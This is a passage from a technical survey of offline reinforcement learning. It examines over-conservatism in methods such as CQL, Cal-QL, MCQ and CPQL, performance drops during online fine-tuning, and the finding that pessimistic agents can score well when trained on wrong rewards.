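*SelfBC* (2024) reports a similar sweep for behaviour constraints, using TD3+BC. It multiplies the imitation term by a factor $\beta$, with $\beta = 1$ as the original method, and records each final policy's normalised score and the mean squared difference between its actions and those in the dataset. The second measurement shows whether a stronger constraint actually kept the policy closer to the data. Adjusting $\beta$ improved the score, but setting it too high risked over-conservatism and setting it too low risked a collapse of the policy.

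### Telling over-conservatism from other failures

A low score can have many causes besides too much pessimism. When Ni and colleagues shortened the simulated episodes for their unpenalised agent, its mean D4RL locomotion score fell to 22.5, below the 57.4 it reached under the heaviest penalty. But its value estimates were then far above the returns it earned, so making it more optimistic would have been the wrong fix. Kumar and colleagues warn that an offline agent can also overfit its dataset, just as a supervised learner can, and they knew of no simple rule for when to stop training. The data may also contain nothing better than what the agent already does.

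Three measurements help to separate these cases.

If the critic predicts much higher returns than the policy earns, it is overestimating, and over-conservatism is unlikely. Estimates below measured returns are weaker evidence of over-conservatism, because CQL's values are low by design, even when it works well. This gap can also nearly vanish when over-conservatism is at its worst, as in the two-action problem, where the critic's error shrank as the policy moved back toward the actions in the data.

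A very strong penalty produces a policy almost identical to the behaviour policy, and anyone with the dataset can check for this similarity without test runs. The similarity is desirable if the data come from an expert, but it may mean the penalty is too strong if the recorded policies are poor or if the agent achieves no higher return than plain behavioural cloning.

**Return rises when the penalty is reduced.** This sign comes closest to the definition of over-conservatism, because the extra return comes from the same data. To check for it, the experimenter needs to keep the other settings fixed, or tune them equally well at each penalty weight, and measure return in test runs. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that online learning provides these measurements, because the agent acts with each intermediate policy to collect more data. Offline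 practitioners usually don't have them, and the first sign requires them too.

In the two-action problem all three signs are present at $\alpha = 5$, although the first is tiny. None of the experiments with simulated robots described here reports all three together:

| Experiment | Values below returns | Policy close to the data | Return rises with less pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues, penalty sweep | not measured | not measured | yes, on most datasets |
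| *SelfBC*, TD3+BC sweep | not measured | measured | yes, for a suitable $\beta$ |
| Kumar and colleagues, two forms of CQL | yes | not measured | yes, on two of three datasets |
| Zhang and colleagues, changes in $\delta$ | only compared with CQL's values | not measured | yes, up to a point |
| Kim and Oh, changes in $\alpha$ | not measured | not measured | depends on $\alpha$ |
| Zhang and colleagues, random-expert mixtures | not measured | not measured | not tested separately |

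The mixture experiment shows only a low score. Kumar and colleagues come close to fully diagnosing the cause of low return on hopper-medium, where the form of CQL with much lower value estimates also had a much lower return. But they changed the form of the penalty, not its weight.

In their 2021 workshop paper *On Overconservatism in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Suri and Shkurti study, mainly through theory, when over-conservatism hurts. One cause they give is that conservative agents implicitly aim at complicated, high-entropy distributions, which are hard to learn. The other is that these agents rely on provably inaccurate approximations. They also use simulated flying tasks to test a feedback controller that adjusts the value estimates. If the second cause is right, an agent can be too pessimistic even when its penalty weight suits the exact version of its algorithm, so the weight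 alone would be a poor measure of the agent's pessimism.

Reducing the penalty can also fail to help even when too much pessimism is the problem. In the grid maze of Singh and colleagues, CQL missed the goal at every penalty weight they tried. A penalty strong enough for the hallways was too strong for the rooms. Someone who varied only that single weight would see no improvement and could wrongly conclude that pessimism was not the cause. Detecting the problem requires measurements for separate groups of states, such as the policy's distance from the data in each part of the maze.

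## Slow fine-tuning and indifference to the reward

The experiments so far mostly measured a policy's return at the end of offline training. A policy with a high return may still get worse as soon as it starts to learn online, or it may have reached that return without using the reward at all.

### Why a conservative agent unlearns its policy

In online fine-tuning, an agent trained offline keeps learning by acting in the environment. A good offline policy should give it a head start, but *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) points to a trend in earlier results where better offline methods often did worse in fine-tuning, even on the same task.

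Nakamoto and colleagues compared CQL, IQL, TD3+BC and AWAC (a form of weighted behavioural cloning) on a simulated robot arm that works from camera images and must pick up an object while avoiding a distractor. All four methods succeeded about half the time after offline training. IQL, TD3+BC and AWAC then improved slowly online. CQL's success rate dropped at once, and the agent needed a long period of online training to return to its starting level. Nakamoto and colleagues call this drop *unlearning*, the word Levine and colleagues used for a collapse during offline training.

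CQL's average Q-value was far below the true returns when fine-tuning began. It then rose sharply, and the policy recovered as the Q-values reached the right scale.

The commuter example shows how low values can cause the drop. Suppose the main road from junction B takes 10 minutes and a lane takes 15. The critic ranks them correctly but values both far too low, at −25 and −30, which does no harm offline. Then the commuter starts driving and tries the lane. The new record raises the lane's value to −15, above the main road's −25, so the agent switches to the slower road.

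If the values were stored in a table, one trip along the main road would correct its value too. With a neural network, the values of many states and actions have to be corrected, and this happens gradually and unevenly. Some poor actions therefore get realistic values while those of good actions are still much too low, and the actor moves towards the poor ones.

### A floor under the values

Cal-QL (calibrated Q-learning) stops pushing a value down once it reaches what a reference policy earns. Nakamoto and colleagues call a Q-function *calibrated* if, in every recorded state,

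$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] \ge V^{\text{ref}}(s)$$

where $\pi$ is the learned policy and $V^{\text{ref}}$ is the true value of the reference policy. To enforce this, they change one part of CQL's penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\left[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\text{ref}}(s)\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

When $Q(s,a)$ is below $V^{\text{ref}}(s)$, the maximum equals $V^{\text{ref}}(s)$, so lowering $Q(s,a)$ further does not reduce the penalty. The change takes one line of code and adds no hyperparameters. The reference policy is usually the behaviour policy, whose value the agent can estimate without bootstrapping by summing the rewards recorded after each state.

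If the logbook's drivers took 12 minutes on average from junction B, the main road's value would stay at −12 or above, and the 15-minute lane would correctly look worse. A lane that takes 11 minutes could still look better than the main road, so the floor limits the loss to the difference between the learned policy and the reference. If the logbook's drivers were very slow, the floor would give little protection.

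Fine-tuning needs values that are neither too low nor too high. If $V^*$ is the value of the best policy and $\pi_k$ the agent's policy in round $k$, the return it gives up in that round is

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi_k}(s) = \Big[V^*(s) - \max_a Q_k(s,a)\Big] + \Big[\max_a Q_k(s,a) - V^{\pi_k}(s)\Big]$$

The first bracket grows with underestimation, which the floor limits, and the second grows with overestimation, which pessimism limits. Nakamoto and colleagues use this to bound the total loss during fine-tuning. Their bound improves on that of a method without pessimism or calibration when the reference policy is close to optimal, but not when the reference policy is poor and the data is broad.

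### Results on eleven tasks

Nakamoto and colleagues tested Cal-QL on four AntMaze datasets, three datasets for a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, three Adroit hand tasks and the camera task. Fine-tuning lasted between 100,000 and 1.25 million steps. The table gives average scores out of 100 before and after it:

| Tasks | CQL | IQL | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (4) | 47 → 90 | 56 → 74 | 47 → 95 |
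| Kitchen (3) | 47 → 53 | 48 → 53 | 42 → 76 |
| Adroit (3) | 28 → 57 | 45 → 75 | 39 → 96 |
| Camera task (1) | 50 → 97 | 49 → 81 | 49 → 99 |
| All 11 | 42 → 71 | 50 → 69 | 44 → 90 |

CQL's scores dropped at the start of fine-tuning in the kitchen, Adroit and camera tasks. They usually recovered, but on the pen-twirling task CQL's score fell from 55 to 13 and was still that low after 300,000 steps. Cal-QL's score rose from 79 to 99 on the same task. Cal-QL greatly reduced the initial drop on all these tasks but didn't always eliminate it. Over the whole of fine-tuning, the average loss (from 0 for none to 1 for the worst possible) was 0.22 for Cal-QL, 0.38 for IQL and 0.41 for CQL.

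Switching off the penalty when the agent goes online does not solve the problem. Nakamoto and colleagues trained with CQL offline and then continued with plain soft actor-critic on old and new data. The average score fell from 42 to 29, and the scores on both large mazes fell to 0.

The benefit of calibration depends on the data. On the standard AntMaze datasets, which cover the mazes broadly, CQL's performance did not drop when fine-tuning began, and Cal-QL's floor on the values rarely took effect. Nakamoto and colleagues then made a narrow dataset in which a scripted controller always walked from one fixed start to one fixed goal. CQL's values were much lower on these data, and its performance dropped when fine-tuning began and did not recover, while Cal-QL's did not drop. Calibration brought no gain on D4RL's locomotion datasets, where fine-tuning raised the average score from 66 to 96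 for CQL and from 60 to 90 for Cal-QL.

IQL's slow progress on the camera task seems to have a different cause, its behaviour constraint. Changing the constraint's strength online and running five times as many training updates per step each had almost no effect. A more aggressive policy update led to unlearning much like CQL's.

### Drops with other causes

Later work confirms that agents often get worse at the start of fine-tuning, but it adds causes other than low value estimates. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) removed the old dataset once fine-tuning began, whereas Nakamoto and colleagues had kept mixing it with the new data. On one kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and IQL then fell to almost 0% and never recovered. Cal-QL's success rate also fell, then recovered but struggled to improve on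 its offline level.

Zhou and colleagues describe a "downward spiral" in the Q-values. The agent's first online steps lead to state-action pairs outside the old data, which have very low Q-values after conservative training. Backups use these low values as targets, which lowers the values of the new pairs too. If the conservative penalty stays on, it lowers them further. For the commuter, a good road would get a low value because it leads to a junction missing from the logbook. This error is the opposite of the one in the lane example, where a poor road looked too good, but both start from values far below the truth.

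However, IQL also collapsed, even though it has no penalty that pushes down the values of unrecorded actions. In a test with Cal-QL, as Zhou and colleagues removed more of the old data, the critic's errors on that data grew while its errors on the new data stayed small. CQL and IQL behaved similarly. The network was losing its fit to the old data while it learned from the new, which can happen without pessimism.

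Their remedy first runs the offline policy unchanged for 5,000 steps to collect familiar data, then trains a standard online agent without pessimism. With the old data removed, this method greatly outperformed the earlier ones. Most of these runs started from Cal-QL's policy and values, so the method builds on calibration more than it replaces it. Keeping the old data and the pessimism prevents the collapse but slows later learning. On three tasks, an online agent trained from scratch with the old data in its buffer overtook Cal-QL.

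Other recent papers point the same way:

- *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces failures to growing errors on the offline data and diverging Q-values. It sorts cases by whether the offline policy or the dataset performs better.
- *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second value function for the online phase. When this function starts from random weights, it often disrupts the policy early on, although it has had no conservative training.
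- Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, find that many algorithms either get worse at first or learn slowly. They blame exploration that overrides the offline policy, and they let the agent explore more only as its measured performance allows.

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) reports that fine-tuning with IQL lowered performance in most of its locomotion environments. On Hopper, performance dropped sharply, then recovered and ended above its offline level after a million steps. These results contradict those of Nakamoto and colleagues less than the study claims. In Nakamoto and colleagues' locomotion results, IQL's average score rose from 60 to 65, but its score fell on 8 of 15 datasets.

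Low value estimates are therefore a convincing explanation for the drop with CQL on narrow data, where a fix aimed at them also removed the drop. But a drop during fine-tuning does not by itself show that an agent was too pessimistic. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) also cautions that Cal-QL can still unlearn its offline training.

### Training on the wrong reward

The second hidden drawback concerns what the agent has learned from. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained standard algorithms on offline datasets after replacing the rewards with zeros, random values between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with the sign reversed. They then scored every policy by the true reward.

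Their five algorithms included CQL and IQL. Two others, ATAC and PSPI, train a critic to give the policy the lowest value that is consistent with the data, and both have theoretical guarantees. The fifth, the decision transformer, imitates recorded sequences given a desired return and has no pessimism. These are ATAC's scores on some of the D4RL datasets, averaged over ten seeds:

| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
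|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d-expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 110.3 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | – | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
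| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

When Li and colleagues tested wrong rewards on Hopper and Walker2d, they also deleted the transitions in which the robot falls. The fair comparison is therefore with the fourth column, which uses the true reward with the same deletions. On hopper-random, the deletions alone raise the score from 5.6 to 18.8.

Even so, the hopper-medium result is surprising. Hopper's true reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, so the negated reward favours an early fall. The agent trained on the negated reward stayed upright for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the recorded episodes, and scored 91.5.

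The effect has clear exceptions. On hopper-medium-replay, ATAC needs the true reward to do well. On halfcheetah-medium, the wrong rewards give about the same score as cloning, and on halfcheetah-medium-expert they do much worse than cloning.

CQL's walker2d-medium score drops from 81.4 to 2.0 with zero rewards, but deleting the walker's falls from the data can account for the whole drop, since the score is 2.1 even with the true reward when the falls are missing. The deletions also confound IQL's results on several datasets. HalfCheetah allows a cleaner test because its episodes never end early. With zero rewards, CQL's score there drops from 30.7 to 1.0 on random data and from 57.2 to 43.2 on medium data, but rises slightly from 75.2 to 81.2 on medium-expert data.

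The runs with wrong rewards also used the true reward in a small way. For each dataset and reward, Li and colleagues chose among up to four pessimism settings for ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL by comparing the trained policies' true scores in tests. An agent that had only the wrong reward could not choose settings this way.

### How pessimism can stand in for the reward

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to what they call a *survival instinct*. A pessimistic agent assigns low values to everything outside the data, so it favours policies that can stay within the data for a long time.

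Suppose every recorded reward is 0, and pessimism values each step outside the data at −2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying within the data forever is worth 0. A path that leaves the data for good after 50 steps is worth

$$-2\times\frac{0.99^{50}}{1-0.99} \approx -121$$

and one that leaves after 500 steps is worth about −1.3. The agent therefore prefers the longest path it can find, although the reward gives it no reason to.

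If the recorded reward is −1 per step, as it might be after a sign change, staying forever is worth −100. Leaving after 50 steps is worth about −160 (−39.5 before leaving and −121 afterwards), so staying is still better. If the pessimistic estimate for the outside were only −0.5 per step, leaving then would be worth about −70 and the agent would leave. The penalty must outweigh any gain from leaving under the wrong reward.

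Staying within the data helps only if doing so also earns good returns under the true reward. In Hopper, a recorded episode ends when the robot falls, so longer episodes tend to be better. Li and colleagues call this a *length bias*. It is strong in hopper-medium, weaker in the medium-replay datasets, and absent in HalfCheetah.

A small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid illustrates the mechanism. Recorded episodes stop early if the agent touches lava, but the agent can stay at the key forever. Pessimistic value iteration finds the same successful policy with all three wrong rewards, while behavioural cloning fails. Cloning copies recorded actions without regard to where they lead, so it can follow them into a place where the recording stops.

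Tasks with a goal can have a similar bias. Li and colleagues trained agents on 15 simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. They marked success as a final state, which counts as staying in the data forever. They cut off failed attempts after 500 steps. Averaged over the 15 tasks, ATAC succeeded 73% of the time with the true reward, 72% with zero rewards and 71% with negated ones. Cloning also reached 71%. The reward made hardly any difference on average, but it made a large difference on a few tasks, such as inserting an object by hand (80% with the true reward and 36% with zero rewards).

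### The conditions of the theorem

Li and colleagues treat the pessimistic agent as if it were solving a constrained problem. Let $\tilde r$ be the wrong reward, and let $c(s,a)$ be 1 for state-action pairs outside the data and 0 for the others. The agent approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\; V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi_{c} \le 0$$

where $V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the policy's return under the wrong reward and $V^\pi_c$ is its discounted number of steps outside the data. In other words, it maximises the wrong reward among policies that never leave the data. Their theorem guarantees a nearly optimal *true* return under these main conditions:

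1. **Coverage.** The data include every state-action pair that the truly optimal policy visits (finite single-policy concentrability).
2. **Enough pessimism.** The algorithm must perform well for every reward function that agrees with $\tilde r$ on the data, including functions that are very negative elsewhere.
3. **Positive data bias.** For every wrong reward in the class considered, any policy that solves the constrained problem to within $\delta$ gives up at most $\epsilon + O(\delta)$ of the true return.

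The error $\delta$ shrinks with more pessimism and more data. Li and colleagues prove the second condition for algorithms including ATAC, PSPI, MOPO and MOReL. Their proofs don't cover CQL or IQL, which is consistent with the weaker results of those two algorithms.

The third condition matters most, and a practitioner can't check it without knowing the true reward. It holds for data from an optimal policy, because the only way to stay within such data is to act optimally. It can also hold for data from mediocre policies, as in hopper-medium. It fails if the data contain several ways to survive and some of them are bad, as in medium-replay. It can also fail for data from an expert who occasionally takes very poor actions, since the data then include those actions.

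Broad coverage therefore raises the best return that an agent can reach with the true reward, but it also means that a wrong reward can do more damage.

The theorem does not explain every case of indifference to the reward, because imitation can also make an agent indifferent. The decision transformer scored between 78.3 and 81.1 on halfcheetah-medium-expert whatever the reward, although it has no pessimism and the dataset has no length bias.

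### Protection against a bad reward

People often find it hard to write down a reward that captures what they want, and online agents are known to exploit mistakes in it. Li and colleagues call offline learning *doubly robust* because, with enough coverage and pessimism, it can succeed if either the reward is right or the data have a positive bias.

The same argument applies to safety. If the data contain only safe states and some policy can stay in them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will rarely reach an unsafe state. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks by deleting every unsafe transition and training ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on 9 tasks, while the best specialised safe-learning method for each task did so on 7. It earned less reward than those methods on 11 of the 16 tasks. On the four circling tasks, it exceeded the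 safety limit by a factor of about 3 to 6. The results are averages over only three seeds, and Li and colleagues call them preliminary.

The protection depends on the data being good. For example, if the recorded decisions are biased against a group of people, a pessimistic agent may reproduce the bias. Relabelling the data with a fairer reward may not correct this, because whatever makes the agent ignore a wrong reward can also make it ignore a correct one.

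### Scores that don't depend on the reward

An agent can therefore score well on a benchmark without having learned from its reward. In the two-action problem with $\alpha = 5$, for example, training CQL on the actual rewards instead of zeros increased its return by only 0.009, out of a possible 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the increase was the full 0.9.

Li and colleagues recommend training each algorithm on wrong rewards as well, as a control. They also use the resulting returns to estimate how strongly a dataset favours good behaviour:

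$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}}$$

Here $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the true returns of the agents trained on each wrong reward. With 100 as the best possible score, ATAC's results give about 11.8 for hopper-medium and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium-expert. A high score on hopper-medium is therefore much weaker evidence that a new method uses the reward well than a high score on halfcheetah-medium-expert is.

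*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies such a control in work on learning reward functions from preferences. It evaluates a learned reward by training an IQL policy on it and comparing that policy's score with those of two other IQL policies, one trained on the true reward and one on zeros. If the true-reward and zero-reward policies score about the same, the dataset cannot be used to tell whether the learned reward is any good. According to the paper, this is likely with expert-only data, on which offline algorithms are largely insensitive to the reward and behave much like behavioural cloning.

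## Weakening, adapting and choosing the level of pessimism

Some methods are designed to keep pessimism but lose less return because of it. Mildly Conservative Q-learning (MCQ) and a 2021 change to CQL make the penalty milder. Conservative Peng's Q(λ), or CPQL, changes the training targets so that a small penalty is enough. Other methods vary the level of caution between states, during training or while the agent acts. Nearly all of these methods still require the user to set a number, and setting it well usually takes test runs in the environment, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

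### A ceiling for unrecorded actions

CQL pushes an unrecorded action's value down with no fixed stopping point. MCQ, which Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead trains that value towards the best recorded value in the same state. In the exact version, recorded actions get an ordinary backup, and every other action gets

$$Q(s,a) = \max_{a'\,:\,\pi_b(a'|s)>0} Q(s,a') - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number. For the commuter, Mill Lane's value drops from the guessed −4 to just below the main road's −10, and High Street's target returns to −15. In the two-action problem, both actions are in the data, so they keep their true values of 1 and 2. The agent always takes action 2, however rare it is. Lyu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy.

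For continuous actions, MCQ trains a generative model of the behaviour policy, as BCQ does, draws several actions from it and uses the highest Q-value among them as the ceiling $y'$. The critic then minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\right] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\left[\big(Q(s,a)-y'(s)\big)^2\right]$$

where $y$ is the usual target and $\lambda$ divides the weight between the two terms.

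The second term applies to every action that the policy proposes, including recorded ones, so some unwanted pessimism comes back. Suppose the policy always takes action 2, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and the generative model is perfect but draws only ten candidates. It misses action 2 about 35% of the time, and the ceiling is then only 1. Action 2 gets a value of about 1.72 instead of 2, which is still well above the value of action 1, so the policy doesn't change. A poor generative model is a bigger risk because it can propose actions that nobody recorded, and the ceiling is then a guess.

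The generative model also takes time to train. Kim and Oh report that MCQ takes about 35% longer to train than CQL. *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a similar aim but adds a behaviour-cloning term to the Bellman backup, much as ReBRAC does.

### An allowance for leaving the data

CQL lowers a policy's value in each state by $\alpha$ times the chi-squared divergence $D(s)$ between the policy and the data. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues designed their multiplier $1+\delta$ to waive part of this charge. In their theory, $\delta$ varies from state to state:

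$$\delta(s) = \min\{D(s),\,\Delta\}$$

The penalty then becomes $\alpha\,(D(s)-\delta(s))$, which is zero while the divergence is below the tolerance threshold $\Delta$. Above the threshold, the penalty applies only to the excess.

In the two-action problem, $D$ reaches 1 when the policy takes action 2 with probability 0.4. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\Delta = 1$, the policy with the highest penalised value takes action 2 40% of the time and earns 1.4, compared with 1.109 with $\Delta = 0$. For a policy to always take action 2 without penalty, $\Delta$ would have to be at least 9, or at least 99 if action 2 made up only 1% of the records. The right $\Delta$ therefore depends on the data, as the right $\alpha$ does.

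An ordinary actor would not find the better policy in this example, because it compares Q-values only within a state, and $\delta(s)$ raises them all equally. The allowance can change only the actor's earlier decisions, by making some later states look less bad.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the values remain lower bounds if $\alpha$ is large enough, but the proof does not cover the version they ran, which replaces $D(s)$ with a constant $\delta$ set by hand. They found that the constant was a satisfactory substitute that made training more stable, and it avoids the extra network needed to estimate $D(s)$. However, a constant raises the values even where the policy matches the data and there is no penalty to offset. The critic then overestimates at every step, which may be why its values grew without limit when $\delta$ was large.

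The gains on hopper-medium and the medium-replay datasets did not extend to the three random datasets, which have the poorest data. There the modified method scored 35.3, 10.7 and 7.2, against 35.4, 10.8 and 7.0 for CQL. On walker2d-expert it scored 108.3, against 153.9 for CQL. The method also resamples and reweights the data, so these scores are weak evidence about the allowance itself.

### Targets from several recorded steps

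CPQL keeps CQL's penalty and changes the target. For a recorded stretch of states, actions and rewards, it works backwards from the end:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\Big[(1-\lambda)\,Q\big(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1})\big) + \lambda\,G_{t+1}\Big]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much the target relies on what happened next in the recorded data rather than on the critic's estimate for the action the policy would choose. It is not a penalty weight. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary target. Kim and Oh use five-step segments.

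Suppose a recorded trip takes High Street and then the main road to the office. The critic's estimate for Mill Lane gives High Street a target of −9, while the recorded trip gives −15. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the target is −12, which removes half of the error before any penalty applies, so a smaller $\alpha$ can correct the rest.

This correction can make values too low. If Mill Lane really took 4 minutes, −9 would be right, and the target of −12 would undervalue High Street because past drivers took a slower road afterwards. In general, repeated backups lead to the values of a *mixture policy*, which at each later step follows the behaviour policy with probability $\lambda$ and the learned policy otherwise. A high $\lambda$ is thus another form of pessimism about the agent's own future decisions, and it does little harm only when the recorded behaviour is good.

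Kim and Oh prove two guarantees for the mixture policy. Leaving out sampling error, its return satisfies

$$J(\text{mixture}) \;\ge\; J(\pi_b) + \frac{\alpha(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D(s)\right]$$

where $D$ now measures the divergence of the learned policy from the data. The formula seems to reward a large $\alpha$, but a large $\alpha$ also draws the policy towards the data and shrinks $D$. In the two-action problem with $\lambda = 0$, the guaranteed gain over imitation is 0.45 at $\alpha = 0.05$ and only 0.0045 at $\alpha = 5$. The actual gains are twice as large, 0.9 and 0.009.

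With $\lambda = 0$ the method is CQL with ordinary targets, so the same inequality also applies to CQL, although Kim and Oh present the result as one that earlier conservative methods had not achieved.

The other guarantee limits the return that the mixture gives up compared with the optimal policy:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\text{mixture}) \;\le\; \frac{2\lambda R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[d_{\text{TV}}(\pi^*,\pi_b)\right] + \alpha\,(1-\lambda)\,K$$

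$K$ depends on how far the learned policy is from the optimal one and from the data. Raising $\lambda$ reduces the weight on $K$, which can be very large, but increases the loss from relying on an imperfect behaviour policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the term for this loss exceeds 200, the largest possible difference in return between two policies, once the optimal and behaviour policies differ by an average of more than 0.02. The bound therefore supports large values of $\lambda$ only for near-expert data.

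Both theorems are about the mixture, but the algorithm trains and outputs only the learned policy. The mixture and the learned policy could perform quite differently if the behaviour policy is poor.

### What the longer targets contribute

CPQL is less sensitive to $\alpha$ than CQL, but it still needs some penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, it scored 102.6 on hopper-medium-replay at $\lambda = 0.3$ and 102.5 at $\lambda = 0.7$. Without the penalty, the scores fell to 24.9 and 45.3. On walker2d-medium at $\lambda = 0.3$, removing the penalty lowered the score from 85.1 to −0.2.

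Kim and Oh searched seven values of $\alpha$ and eight of $\lambda$. On 4 of their 29 datasets, the best $\lambda$ was 0, so the reported score does not involve longer targets at all:

| Dataset | Chosen $\alpha$ | CQL | CPQL with $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 0.1 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 0.1 | 47.0 | 66.6 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 3 | 96.3 | 98.0 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 5 | 14.9 | 46.6 |

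A weaker penalty is the obvious explanation for the gain of about 20 points on the first two, since Kim and Oh give 5 and 10 as the usual penalty weights for CQL. Differences in code and network size may also matter, because they took the CQL scores from earlier papers. Their own run of CQL reached 99.6 on hopper-medium-replay after a third of the usual training, while the main comparison lists 88.7. The same factors probably explain some of CPQL's lead over CQL on the other datasets. These results are good evidence that CQL's usual settings are over-conservative on some data, but weaker evidence that fixing this requires a new target.

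Other ways of using several recorded steps did less well than CPQL when combined with CQL's penalty. Three of them learned faster than CPQL for the first 200,000 updates, but their scores then fell. CPQL is slightly slower than CQL, taking 42.4 seconds per 1,000 updates compared with 40.6. Kim and Oh acknowledge that single-step targets can be preferable on low-quality data.

The fine-tuning experiments used 250,000 offline training steps followed by 300,000 online steps, which kept the longer targets but removed the penalty. The agent either avoided the initial drop in performance or recovered from it quickly, and its average Q-value rose gradually. When training switched from CQL to plain soft actor-critic, a larger offline $\alpha$ produced a deeper drop. Cal-QL avoided the drop but improved much more slowly.

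These are learning curves on D4RL's locomotion tasks, where Nakamoto and colleagues had already found that Cal-QL's calibration brings no gain. The kitchen, hand and narrow-maze datasets, on which CQL's performance dropped most at the start of fine-tuning, would be a harder test for CPQL.

### One critic for many levels of confidence

An agent could also learn values for many levels of pessimism and decide between them later. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022) do this in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their critic takes a number $\delta$ as an additional input, and its output should satisfy

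$$\Pr\big[\,Q(s,a,\delta) \le Q^*(s,a)\,\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

where $Q^*$ is the value under the best policy. A small $\delta$ asks for a bound that is almost certainly low enough, so it produces cautious values. Hong and colleagues derive a Bellman backup that trains the values for all levels together, and they prove that the estimates are lower bounds at the requested confidence.

The earlier choice between two arms shows what the extra input does. By Hoeffding's inequality, the lower bound for an arm with $n$ pulls is its average minus $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$:

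| $\delta$ | Arm A (100 pulls, average 0.5) | Arm B (4 pulls, average 0.8) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.51 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.26 | A |

The choice changes at $\delta \approx 0.32$. An ordinary pessimistic agent has to commit to one row before it acts, whereas a confidence-conditioned agent adjusts $\delta$ using what it observes while acting. It might begin with B, then move to a more cautious level and switch to A if B's rewards are low, or stay with B if it is as good as it looked. A few pulls give the agent the information it needs to make this choice, which the dataset lacked.

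This only works if the agent can make those pulls and recover from bad ones. The extra levels don't help a doctor choosing a single irreversible treatment or a robot whose first bad step ends the episode. Hong and colleagues report better results than existing conservative methods on several tasks with discrete actions, but these results don't show whether the advantage extends to continuous control. Some of the gain comes from learning during the test rather than from better use of the dataset, as with Ni and colleagues' agent that remembers its earlier pulls.

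### Penalty weights that change during training

Training itself adjusts the penalty in the method that Wang, Li and colleagues presented in 2025 in *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They train several critics and measure the uncertainty $H(s,a)$ by the standard deviation of the critics' estimates. With $\bar Q$ as the average estimate, the target for a recorded action is

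$$r + \gamma\left[\bar Q(s',a') - \beta\,H(s',a')\right]$$

For actions that the policy proposes in recorded states, there is no reward or next state to use. Each critic's target there is its own current value minus a penalty:

$$Q_m(s,a) - \omega\,H(s,a)$$

This second penalty should apply only to actions outside the data, so a generative model estimates how likely the behaviour policy is to take each proposed action. The method exempts the $N$ most likely actions and penalises the rest.

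Wang and colleagues treat the weights $\beta$ and $\omega$ as learnable and multiply each by the average size of the gap between target and estimate. For $\omega$, that means minimising

$$\omega \times \mathbb{E}\left[\,\big|\text{target} - Q_m(s,a)\big|\,\right]$$

But the gap here is the penalty, $\omega H$, so the loss equals $\omega^2\,\mathbb{E}[H]$ and is smallest at $\omega = 0$. If the code follows the published formula, training can only lower $\omega$ from a positive starting value, and lowers it faster when the critics disagree more. The rule therefore acts more like a gradual removal of the penalty than a way to fit the level of pessimism to the data.

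The starting value of $\omega$ therefore matters. On walker2d-medium, 5 did best and 3 did worst of the values tested. The cut-off $N$ also mattered, with 100 doing better than 50, 600 or 1,100. Starting values of $\beta$ between 0.0001 and 0.1 made little difference.

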